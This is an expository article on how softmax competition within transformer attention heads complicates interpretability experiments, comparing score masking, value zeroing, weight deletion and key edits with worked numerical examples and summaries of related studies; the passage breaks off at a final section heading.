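# Softmax competition in attention and the modularity of causal roles in transformers

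## Attention heads, interventions and modularity

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually of text, by repeatedly moving information between positions in the sequence. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. Attention heads move this information. At each position, a head takes a weighted average over the positions it can read. The softmax function produces the weights, which always sum to one. The positions compete in the sense that more weight on one leaves less for the rest.

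This competition makes it harder to study what the parts of a transformer do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, often change a part and measure the effect on the output. The results are easiest to interpret when the change is confined to that part, a condition philosophers of causation call modularity. The dispute over softmax competition is largely about whether an attention head satisfies this condition. It may not, because a change to one position alters the weights on all the others.

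### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token occupies a numbered position. At each position, the model's task is to predict the next token. A model that writes from left to right can use only information from that position and the ones before it.

The model turns every token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and then amends this vector layer by layer. A standard layer has two parts: an attention module containing several heads, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Each part reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel,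 since the layers exchange information only through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as the initial vector plus everything that later components have added:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

The sum makes it reasonable to ask what a single component contributed, but it leaves out layer normalization, the rescaling that most transformers apply to the stream before a component reads it. Barez and colleagues omit this step because, for a fixed input, it amounts to little more than multiplication by a number. However, an experimenter who alters the stream may alter that number as well. Normalization is therefore another way, unrelated to the softmax, for one change to reach many places, and an experiment that does not separate the two cannot show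 which of them produced an effect.

### What one head computes

Let $x_t$ be the residual stream at position $t$, where the head is reading, and $x_s$ the stream at a source position $s$. The head has three learned matrices, which produce three kinds of vector:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s, \qquad v_s = W_V x_s$$

The query $q_t$ encodes what would count as a match for the reading position. The key $k_s$ encodes what the source position has to offer for matching, and the value $v_s$ is the content that the head will copy from there. The head compares the query with each key by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and scales it by the square root of $d$, the length of these vectors. The result is the score:

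$$z_{t,s} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The scaling helps training because gradients can otherwise vanish in the softmax (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*).

Up to this point every source position has its own number, and no position's number depends on another's. The softmax ends that. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, the normalizer $N_t$:

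$$a_{t,s} = \frac{e^{z_{t,s}}}{N_t}, \qquad N_t = \sum_{s' \le t} e^{z_{t,s'}}$$

The weight $a_{t,s}$ on position $s$ is a quotient whose numerator involves one key and whose denominator involves all of them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) concludes that methods that extract the representation of a single token cannot report this weight, because it depends on the residual streams of several tokens.

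Finally the head averages the values by these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position $t$:

$$o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

From here on, we use a small example in which one query attends to three keys: a sink, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value is a single number and the output matrix is the identity.

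| Key | Exponentiated score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The normalizer is 10 and the head's output is 0.2. The weights depend only on the ratios among the exponentiated scores, so 60, 30 and 10 would give the same weights.

Real heads routinely give the largest weight to a position that adds nothing, as in the first row. An attention sink is a position, often the first token, that receives much of the weight whatever its content. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) found strong sinks in randomly selected heads, many of which seem to do nothing on the input in question. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) observes that a head that does not attend to the relevant token has to attend to irrelevant ones.

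### Competition stays within one head

Each attention head in a layer has its own softmax. This is slightly hard to see in the usual textbook formula, which stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the formula is equivalent to running the heads separately and adding their outputs. They describe the heads of a layer as independent and additive. Increasing a token's weight in one head does not reduce any token's weight in the layer's other heads.

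Each attention head applies the softmax separately for each query, so a key competes only with the other keys that the same query attends to in that head. The queries at positions 12 and 13, for example, each distribute a full unit of attention weight. In grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses, several heads share one set of keys and values, so changing a shared key affects all of them, but each head still normalizes its own scores.

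Attention heads can compete with each other, but only if the architecture is designed for it. *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) applies a softmax across the heads of a model with linear attention, a design that needs less compute because it drops the softmax over keys. According to the paper, without normalization over the whole context, a strong match can't reduce the weight on a poor one. Attention then spreads thinly, and the model does badly at retrieving one exact item from many similar ones. On this account, the dependence between weights that complicates experiments also helps the model retrieve the right item.

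### Where a head reads and what it copies

An attention head uses its query and key matrices only to compute the attention scores, and its value and output matrices only to compute its output given the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore analyse a head as two circuits. The query-key circuit determines which positions the head reads, and the output-value circuit determines how reading a given position affects the prediction.

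They find evidence of the split in the mistakes of very small models. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both phrases, the head attends from the last word back to "keep". What it copies from "keep" cannot depend on whether that last word is "in" or "at", so it has to promote "mind" and "bay" together. As a result, the model also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" somewhat more likely.

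Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the circuits separately. The model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with those weights held fixed. In their one-layer model without MLPs, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, and each source position contributes a separate term. This result depends on the weights staying fixed. In the main text, they treat each weight as a function of the reading token and the source token, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is strictly a function of every token the head can read. This dependence matters little when describing a head without intervening on it, but it matters more when someone changes tokens or keys.

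### Intervening on a network

A head can put most of its weight on a word without that word mattering much to the model's prediction. Kadem and Zheng recount the evidence for this. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found attention patterns very different from a model's own that produced the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that deleting the most heavily weighted tokens often made little difference, while deleting lightly weighted ones could be disastrous. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, conclude that uncovering a network's causal structure requires intervening on it as well as looking at its attention patterns. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, contrast neural networks with the human brain because researchers can intervene on a network's insides and so study its mechanisms rigorously.

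The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measures how much worse the model performs. The average is often safer, because a zero may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Michel and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments Kadem and Zheng describe, removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most had little effect on performance in the tasks tested.

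Patching replaces an activation (any intermediate result of the computation) with one from a different input. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the experimenter stores its activations. In the second, the model completes the same sentence about Germany with "Berlin". The third run repeats the sentence about Germany, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the first run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carried information that the model uses to name the capital. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the names for patching and closely related techniques.

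One formula covers both methods. Barez and colleagues define the importance of a component $S$ on input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is some measure of its output, such as the lead of the right answer over a wrong one, and $\tilde h$ is the replacement activation. The rest of the computation then runs as it normally would. Numbers of this sort are the usual basis for assigning a component its causal role, meaning what it contributes to the model's behaviour, as shown by what would change if it were changed.

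Inferring a component's role from the measured effect of an intervention requires that the intervention affect the outcome only through that component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an inert drug whose patients recover because they expect to, so giving them the drug causes their recovery but the drug itself does not. Kadem and Zheng warn of a comparable problem in transformers, where the effect of removing one component often depends on which others are present, because heads interact through the residual stream, layer normalization couples representations, and later components compensate for missing ones. These mechanisms all involve relations between components or changes to the stream that connects them, whereas the softmax couples the keys within a single head and would do so even in a model with only one head.

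Softmax competition doesn't complicate an intervention that overwrites a head's whole output, because the head has already applied its attention weights. It matters when the intervention happens inside the head. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) tests whether certain heads in Qwen3-14B affect a decision through the positions they attend to. At the token where the model decides, the experiment removes those positions from one head's softmax, renormalizes over the remaining keys, and lets every other head and layer run as usual. The paper compares the result with blocking an equal number of matched tokens and concludes that the heads do act through the positions they attend to. Although the intervention directly changes only one head, it changes the weight of every remaining key in that head.

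### Modularity

Modularity is the condition that an intervention on one variable leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If someone sets the flame by hand, with kerosene and a match, the old rule for the flame no longer applies, but a low flame still gives rare meat. The meat may come out differently after the intervention, but the rule relating it to the flame stays the same. James Woodward's version of the requirement, quoted in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), is that distinct mechanisms should be changeable, at least in principle, independently of one another. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that there can be causation without modularity.

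Where modularity fails, experiments become hard to interpret. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains that the effects of changing a variable become mixed up with the act of changing it. An experimenter can then measure a difference but cannot tell what caused it.

Consider again the head with three keys, and suppose an experimenter alters only the sink's key. A and B keep their own keys, scores and values. But if the sink's score changes, their weights of 0.3 and 0.1 must change too, because the sink contributes 6 to the normalizer of 10. Whether the experimenter has also intervened on A and B depends on whether the weight on each key counts as a mechanism in its own right. If the weights are only outputs of the softmax, the experimenter has changed only the sink's key, and the same rule has returned new values. If each weight is a mechanism that an experimenter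 should be able to alter separately, then intervening on the sink also intervenes on A and B.

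## How changing one key changes the weight on all the others

When an experimenter masks a key, the softmax divides that key's weight among the other keys in exact proportion to the weights they already have. The change in the head's output, the effect of a small change in score and the effect of adding keys all follow from this rule. The formulas below concern one query in one head, so they omit the query index and write $a_k$ for the weight on key $k$.

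### Masking a key

To mask key $j$, an experimenter sets its score to minus infinity before the softmax, an intervention also known as attention knockout. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive what happens to the other weights. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the normalizer $N$ loses exactly one term, $e^{z_j}$. Because $a_j = e^{z_j}/N$, that term equals $a_j N$, and the new normalizer is

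$$N' = N - a_j N = (1 - a_j)\,N$$

Every other key keeps its score, and therefore its numerator. Only the denominator changes:

$$a'_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{(1 - a_j)\,N} = \frac{a_k}{1 - a_j}$$

When a key is masked, all the remaining weights grow by the same factor. They summed to $1 - a_j$ before the masking and sum to one afterwards, so together they gain the $a_j$ that the masked key lost.

In the example with a sink, A and B, masking one key at a time gives these results:

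| Masked key | Normalizer | Weight on sink | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sink | 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A | 7 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.143 | −0.143 |
| B | 9 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |

Masking the sink raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the sink added nothing to it. Masking A, which added 0.3, lowers the output from 0.2 to −0.143. Subtracting A's contribution would give only −0.1, but masking A also gives B's negative value more weight.

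The formula also covers masking several keys at once if $a_j$ is replaced by their total weight. At least one key must remain, or the denominator is zero. *PeekKV* (2026) points out that a left-to-right model always meets this condition when the masked key is at an earlier position, because the current position always gives some weight to itself.

### How far the output moves

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. Engineers delete some of these entries to save memory, so they want to know exactly how each deletion changes the output. For a given query, deleting a token from the cache has the same effect on a head as masking its key. *CAOTE* (2025) therefore scores each token by how much deleting it would change the attention output, and *DropKV* (2026) states the change as a lemma.

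Let $o = \sum_k a_k v_k$ be the weighted average of the values, before the output matrix. Masking key $j$ removes the term $a_j v_j$ and scales up what is left:

$$o' = \frac{o - a_j v_j}{1 - a_j}$$

Subtracting the old output gives

$$o' - o = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

The output moves directly away from the masked value by $a_j/(1 - a_j)$ times the original distance between them. This factor is about 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 99 for a weight of 0.99. For the sink in the example, the factor is 1.5 and the difference is 0.2, so the output rises by 0.3. The output matrix is linear, so multiplying both sides by it gives the change in what the head adds to the residual stream.

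If $v_j$ equals $o$, masking key $j$ doesn't change the head's output, however large the key's weight. Suppose the sink had a value of 0.5 instead of 0. The output would then be 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. Masking the sink would move its 60% of the weight to the other keys, and the output would still be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An experimenter would measure no effect from masking the sink, even though it supplied more than half of the output. After masking, the head outputs the weighted average of the other keys' values, so masking has no effect whenever the masked key's value equals that average.

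*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) concludes that a token is important only if it receives appreciable attention and its value differs from the current output. This applies when a token is deleted and the remaining weights are rescaled. In the altered example, the sink fails the second condition even though the head copies a good deal from it.

The effects of masking different keys do not add up either. For a set $J$ with total weight $P_J$, the same algebra gives

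$$o' - o = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} a_j\,(o - v_j)}{1 - P_J}$$

The numerator is a sum over the masked keys, but the keys share one denominator, so adding their separate effects does not give the joint effect. In the original example, masking the sink alone moves the output by 0.3 and masking A alone moves it by −0.343, which sum to about −0.04. Masking both leaves only B, with a weight of one, so the output falls from 0.2 to −1, a change of −1.2. Every weight and value in the formula comes from the unmodified run, so an experimenter can calculate the joint effect on the head without another run.

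### Small changes of score

An experimenter can also nudge a score instead of removing it, or use gradients to estimate what a nudge would do. Raising $z_j$ increases both the numerator of $a_j$ and the normalizer. For every other key it increases only the normalizer. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_j} = a_j(1 - a_j), \qquad \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial z_j} = -a_j a_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

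For the sink's score, these derivatives are 0.24 for the sink's own weight, −0.18 for A's and −0.06 for B's. They sum to zero because the weights always sum to one. If the sink's score rises by 0.1, the derivatives give estimated weights of 0.624, 0.282 and 0.094, which match the exact values to three decimal places. A loses three times as much weight as B because it started with three times as much, so both lose the same fraction of their weight.

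Putting the derivatives into the weighted average shows how the output responds:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o)$$

Apart from its sign, this gradient is the masking formula without the denominator $1 - a_j$. It therefore gives the right direction for masking's effect on the head's output but underestimates the size. The error is small for a key with little weight, but for a key with a weight of 0.99, whose gradient has nearly vanished, the effect of masking is 100 times as large as the gradient suggests.

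### The ratio between two weights

Whatever happens to the sink, A has three times the weight of B. The ratio is 0.3 to 0.1 in the unmodified head and 0.75 to 0.25 with the sink masked. Dividing one weight by another shows why, since the normalizer cancels:

$$\frac{a_A}{a_B} = \frac{e^{z_A}/N}{e^{z_B}/N} = e^{z_A - z_B}$$

The ratio of A's weight to B's depends only on their own two scores, so the sink can change their total weight but not that ratio.

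Choice theorists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it goes back to a model of choice that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out Luce's choice axiom, which says that the probability of choosing $a$ from a menu equals the probability that the choice falls within a smaller menu containing $a$, times the probability of choosing $a$ when only the smaller menu is available. The axiom is equivalent to the condition that the odds of $a$ against $b$ do not depend on what else is available. Attention weights satisfy it. A and B have a combined weight of 0.4, and A gets 0.75 of the total when only the two compete, so A's weight is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Luce also proved that any rule that satisfies the axiom and gives every option a positive probability is a softmax over some set of scores.

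Luce's theory concerns the probabilities of choices, but the same mathematics applies to attention. An attention head reads all the keys in fixed proportions rather than choosing one at random. Riday, Shajalal and Stevens (2026), in *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations*, adapt Luce's axiom to another case without chance, dividing a legislator's standing among several committees. They also prove that the obvious alternative, dividing each raw score by a common total, fails when some scores are positive and others negative, because no single denominator makes all the shares positive. Attention scores can also have either sign, and exponentiating them first avoids this problem.

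The ratio between the weights on A and B stays the same only while their scores do. Masking another key in one head leaves that head's scores for A and B unchanged, because the mask is applied after the model computes them. But the head's altered output can change the scores in later layers, and with them the ratio between any two weights there.

Replacing a word in the input breaks the condition in a similar way. Suppose someone replaces the third word of a sentence, and a head at the tenth position attends to the fifth and sixth. In the first layer, the keys at the fifth and sixth positions depend only on the words there, so the ratio between their weights is unchanged. By the second layer, all three positions may contain information from the third word, so both keys and the query can change. Any resulting change in the ratio comes from the scores, because the second layer's softmax would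 preserve the ratio if the two scores stayed the same.

### From a head's weights to a predicted word

Wahba and colleagues extend the calculation from the head's output to the model's prediction. They study vision-language models, which describe images in words, to find which heads supply the visual evidence for each word. A direct test would mask image positions in one head at a time and measure how far the word's score falls. This is slow with more than a thousand heads per model, so they approximate the result with gradients.

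They measure the word's score immediately after the head's own layer, by applying the model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream there. Let $G_k$ be the rate at which this score rises as the weight on key $k$ increases, and let $\bar G = \sum_k a_k G_k$ be the average of these rates under the head's weights. If the experimenter masks a set of image positions $R$, the word's score drops by approximately

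$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

Subtracting $\bar G$ accounts for redistribution. Masking a position removes its contribution to the word's score, but its weight moves to other positions and contributes there. A position therefore counts in favour of the word only if it contributes more per unit of weight than the average. If its gradient is positive but below average, its term is negative, and masking it should raise the word's score. The formula has the same structure as the one for the head's output, with gradients in place of values. In the example with three keys, if the score to explain is the output itself, each gradient equals the key's value, and the formula gives the exact drop from masking A, 0.343.

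In a real model the formula is only approximate, because the word's score is not a linear function of the weights. To test the approximation, Wahba and colleagues masked the relevant positions in each head for about a thousand words in each of six models and compared the measured drops with the predicted ones. The two sets of drops ranked the heads almost identically, with a median rank correlation between 0.9994 and 0.9999, depending on the model. This strongly supports the formula as an account of what happens within one layer. It is much weaker evidence about the model's final answer, because neither the measured nor the predicted drops include the response of later layers.

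In a separate experiment, Wahba and colleagues measured the effect on the final answer. They took the heads that their method ranked highest for a word, typically 60 to 70, and masked the whole image in all of them together. This lowered the word's log-probability by 0.21 to 0.88 nats (units of the natural logarithm) on one set of photographs and by 0.53 to 1.75 nats on another. Masking the image in the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04 nats. When they instead chose the heads that gave the image the most attention, the effect was at most 37% as large as with their own method. The weight a head gives to an image is thus a poor guide to how much the head matters, as one would expect if importance also depends on what the weight would contribute elsewhere.

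### Adding keys

Text normally gets longer, so in ordinary use heads gain keys far more often than they lose them. The formulas then run in reverse. If a new key $c$ ends up with weight $a_c$, every existing weight shrinks by the factor $1 - a_c$, and the output moves towards the new value:

$$a'_k = (1 - a_c)\,a_k, \qquad o' - o = a_c\,(v_c - o)$$

When new keys are added, the existing keys' weights keep their ratios and order, but those keys can still lose most of their weight even if each new key has a low score. Adding forty keys to the example, each with an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 0, raises the normalizer from 10 to 50, even though none of them scores higher than B. A still has the second-highest weight, but that weight falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and the head's output falls from 0.2 to 0.04.

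Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, tested four trained models on questions from the BABILong benchmark that a model can answer from a single supporting fact, such as where a person went. They presented the fact either alone or with about 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 tokens of background text. At the position where the model has to answer, they recorded how the attention heads ranked and weighted the fact's tokens, averaging over all heads and layers.

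When 4,000 tokens of background were added, 50 times as many other tokens ranked at least as high as a token of the fact. The total weight on the fact fell to 0.435 of its original level, and the share of its tokens among the 64 most heavily weighted positions dropped by 63.8 percentage points. The loss on the correct answer rose in all four models, and accuracy fell by 10 to 23 points, although the uncertainty interval for Llama-3-8B, which had the smallest fall, included no change.

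In Qwen-2.5-7B, the probability that a given competing token ranked at least as high as a token of the fact fell from 0.475 to 0.224, and it fell similarly in the other three models. This is probably because the 30 or so competitors present at the start came from the same short story as the fact, while most of the added text had nothing to do with the question. But the number of competitors grew more than a hundredfold, which far outweighed the drop in each one's probability.

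Mudarisov and colleagues express this in a simple model. Suppose $K$ of the $L$ tokens in a context are needed, and each of the others has probability $p$ of outranking the weakest of them. To be sure of including every needed token, one has to keep on average this many of the top-ranked tokens:

$$K + (L - K)\,p$$

If five tokens out of 40 are needed and $p$ is 0.4, the expected number is 19. If the context grows to 4,000 tokens and $p$ falls to 0.2, the expected number rises to 804.

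The experiment shows that a fixed fact loses rank and weight as text accumulates, but softmax competition is only part of the cause. The added text also changes the residual stream at every later position, including the answering position, which alters the queries and keys that later layers use to compute scores. In a single head with fixed scores, a fall to 0.435 would mean that the background had multiplied the normalizer by about 2.3. The measurements do not separate the effect of a larger normalizer from the effect of changes in the fact's own scores.

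### Dropping tokens with and without rescaling

How many tokens a model needs also depends on whether the weight of the removed tokens is redistributed to the rest. Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the $n$ most heavily weighted tokens for every query in every head and looked for the smallest $n$ that preserved the model's performance. In one version of the experiment, they set the other weights to zero and left the kept weights unchanged, so the total fell below one. In the other, they rescaled the kept weights to sum to one, as masking does.

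Let $M$ be the total weight of the kept tokens, $\mu_S$ the weighted average of their values and $\mu_T$ that of the dropped ones. If nothing earlier in the network has changed, the errors in the head's output (the full output minus the reduced one) are

$$e_{\text{no rescaling}} = (1 - M)\,\mu_T, \qquad e_{\text{rescaling}} = (1 - M)(\mu_T - \mu_S)$$

Rescaling helps when the dropped values resemble the kept ones, because the kept tokens can then stand in for the rest. It increases the error when the dropped values are closer to zero than to the kept average. This happens with the sink in the example, where dropping it without rescaling causes no error but rescaling shifts the output by 0.3.

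The table gives the smallest sufficient $n$ for three models. For ordinary text, $n$ was sufficient if the average prediction loss rose by no more than 5%. For the BABILong questions, it was sufficient if the loss on the answer rose by no more than 0.10 nats. The two BABILong numbers are for questions with no background text and with 4,000 tokens of it.

| Model | Ordinary text, no rescaling | Ordinary text, rescaling | Questions, no rescaling | Questions, rescaling |
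|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33 | 15 | 32 → 64 | 16 → 16 |
| Gemma-7B | 226 | 7 | 64 → 760 | 32 → 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 8 | 8 → none found up to 256 | 8 → 16 |

Gemma-7B apparently needed 226 tokens per query on ordinary text without rescaling, but only seven when their weights were rescaled to sum to one. Most of the 226 must have served to keep the output at its usual size, since the model could do without their particular content. Mudarisov and colleagues give an extreme case in which every token has the same value, so a single token carries all the information, yet the number needed without rescaling can grow in proportion to the context. Gemma-7B was also unusually sensitive in its first layer, where keeping only the top 128 tokens, without rescaling, in that layer alone raised the loss by 70.9%. Its successor, Gemma-2-9B, needed only 12 tokens without rescaling, so the large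 number is peculiar to Gemma-7B.

Rescaling did not always help. When Mudarisov and colleagues ranked tokens by the size of weight times value rather than weight alone, and allowed the loss to rise by 10%, Mistral-7B needed 11 tokens with rescaling and nine without. They could not confirm that the two versions of the experiment on ordinary text used the same passages. Small differences in those columns are therefore unreliable, but a difference in passages is very unlikely to explain the drop from 226 to 7.

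On the questions, adding 4,000 tokens of background raised the number of tokens that Gemma-7B needed from 64 to 760 without rescaling, but the number stayed at 32 with rescaling. Much of the increase that looked like competition from the background therefore came from the attention weight removed along with the dropped tokens. Some increase remained under a different criterion, even with rescaling. When the loss on the answer could rise by 0.20 nats, Gemma-7B needed eight tokens without background and 32 with it.

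## Different ways to switch off a key and what each one tests

Masking A and setting its value to zero both switch A off, but in the running example masking lowers the head's output from 0.2 to −0.143, while value zeroing lowers it to −0.1. The results differ because masking moves A's weight to the sink and B, whereas value zeroing leaves the weight on A, where it adds nothing. The difference is larger for the sink. Masking it raises the output to 0.5, but zeroing its value has no effect because the value was already zero. Interpreting such a result therefore requires knowing which intervention the experimenter used.

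### Six interventions

The table describes only what happens inside the head. Later layers respond to the head's altered output as they normally would, unless the experimenter also freezes their attention patterns.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score masking | One score, to minus infinity, and so all the weights | Other scores, all values | What would the head output if it could not read this position? |
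| Weight deletion | One weight, to zero, after the softmax | Other weights, all values | What would the output be without this position's contribution? |
| Value zeroing | One value vector, to zero | All weights | What if the head read this position as usual but copied nothing from it? |
| Value replacement | One value vector, to one from another input | All weights | Does it matter which content the head copies from here? |
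| Editing the key vector | One key, and so its score and all the weights | Other keys, all values | What makes the head read this position? |
| Pattern freezing | Any earlier part of the computation | The weights of the chosen heads | How much of an effect depends on what heads copy rather than on where they read? |

A single formula gives the change in the head's output for score masking, weight deletion, value zeroing and value replacement:

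$$o' - o = a_j\,(r - v_j)$$

Here $r$ is what replaces the key's own value. In value replacement it is the new value, and in weight deletion and value zeroing it is zero. In score masking it is the weighted average of the competitors' values, because the competitors receive the key's weight. The score masking case is the earlier masking formula, rearranged. When A is the key, that average is −0.143, so masking changes the output by 0.3 × (−0.143 − 1) = −0.343. Value zeroing changes it by 0.3 × (0 − 1) = −0.3.

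Masking therefore compares a key's value with the average of its competitors, while value zeroing compares it with zero. The two comparisons can even point in opposite directions. Suppose the sink keeps its weight of 0.6 but has a different value:

| Sink's value | Normal output | Effect of masking | Effect of value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
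| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

If the sink's value is 0.2, masking the sink suggests that it lowers the output, while zeroing its value suggests that it raises the output. Both results are correct because the sink adds 0.12 to the output, but A and B would add more with the same weight.

### Removing a contribution without redistribution

Weight deletion and value zeroing both remove the term $a_j v_j$ and leave the other terms unchanged, so they give the same head output. Of the methods that completely remove a key's contribution, only score masking increases the attention weights of the other keys.

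Value zeroing leaves the attention pattern intact, so an experimenter can still see that the head gives A a weight of 0.3. Weight deletion sets A's weight to zero, so the pattern sums to 0.7 and measures that treat it as a probability distribution no longer apply directly. However, weight deletion keeps A's value, so the gradient with respect to A's weight still shows the effect of restoring a little of that weight, whereas after value zeroing this gradient is zero.

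Each position has one value vector per head, so zeroing that vector removes the position's content for every query that reads it in that head. An experimenter can instead delete the attention weight for a single query and leave the others unchanged.

Neither method removes A from the softmax, so A still contributes 3 to the normalizer of 10. If A's exponentiated score rose to 13, B's weight would fall from 0.1 to 0.05 and the output would move from −0.1 to −0.05, even though the head copies nothing from A. If A is masked instead, its original score has no effect on the head's output.

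A simple factor connects the output after value zeroing with the output after masking:

$$o_{\text{zeroed}} = (1 - a_j)\,o_{\text{masked}}$$

For A this gives 0.7 × −0.143 = −0.1, and for the sink 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) proves a more general version, in which each value is multiplied by its own non-negative number, or gate. This has the same effect as first multiplying the weights by the gates, then rescaling them to sum to one, and finally scaling the head's whole output. Value zeroing is the case where one gate is zero and the others are one. If a head has 99% of its weight on the zeroed key, value zeroing gives a hundredth of the output that masking would give.

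A paper's formulas can omit this factor even when its code includes it. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) writes its masks outside the softmax for simplicity but applies them inside the softmax in its experiments, and shows that the two agree up to a normalization factor. That factor varies with the query and the input. It is 1/0.7 when A is masked and 1/0.4 when the sink is masked.

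Weight deletion also produces a pattern that the head could not produce itself. No set of scores would reduce A's weight to zero and leave the sink at 0.6 and B at 0.1. A related objection came up in an older debate, mostly about recurrent networks, over whether attention weights explain predictions. To find the alternative attention patterns mentioned earlier, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, replaced a model's whole set of weights with a shuffled or specially constructed one. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this treats each weight as a standalone unit, although a trained component computes them together. Their point still holds for attention heads, which cannot vary their weights one at a time.

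### How much redistribution matters in a masking experiment

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, used score masking to study how irrelevant images mislead Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They showed it one relevant image and five distractors. In layers 9 to 17 of its 28 layers, they stopped the text after the images from attending to the distractors. This corrected 47% of the errors the distractors had caused, and only 5% of the answers the model had got right became wrong. When they stopped only the final position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the distractors, they corrected just 3% of the errors. The distractors' influence therefore seems to pass through the text of the question.

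They describe all other attention connections as unchanged. The connections remain, but their weights increase, including those on the relevant image. Some of the improvement could therefore come from attending more to the relevant image, rather than from no longer attending to the distractors.

Their measurements suggest this effect is small on average. The question's tokens put about 10 to 15% of their attention on images, and with five distractors, 23 to 39% of that went to the relevant image. The distractors therefore had roughly 6 to 12% of the total weight, and masking them would increase the other weights by about 6 to 13%. Individual heads that attend mostly to distractors could change far more. Setting the distractors' weights to zero for the same text positions, without rescaling the other weights, would separate the two explanations. Zeroing the distractors' values would not separate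 them, because image positions use those values too.

### Editing the key vector

Setting a key vector to zero does not switch the key off, because its dot product with every query becomes zero and its exponentiated score becomes 1. If A's key is zero, the exponentiated scores are 6, 1 and 1, so A keeps a weight of 0.125, and the output is 0. B's exponentiated score is already 1, so zeroing its key changes nothing.

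The result of zeroing a key also depends on the absolute size of the scores. Exponentiated scores of 60, 30 and 10 give the same weights as 6, 3 and 1, but with the larger scores, zeroing A's key would reduce A's weight to 0.014 and move the output to −0.127. Masking A gives an output of −0.143 in both cases.

Key edits are more useful for finding out why a position attracts attention. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2026) used a version of this method to study the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy plans 50 actions at a time, with one token for each, and earlier work had called the first and last of these tokens sinks. In the first layer, at the start of planning, these two tokens received 7.2% of the attention within the plan, compared with 4.0% if all 50 tokens had equal shares.

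Zheng and colleagues kept the content of the queries and keys and changed only the rotation that encodes their positions. Without the rotation, the share of attention fell to 4.0%. When they gave the two extreme positions to tokens in the middle of the plan, those tokens received 7.0% of the attention. The extra attention in that layer therefore comes from the tokens' positions, not their content. The test doesn't show whether the policy uses information from the tokens at those positions.

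### A robot policy in which masking and value zeroing disagreed

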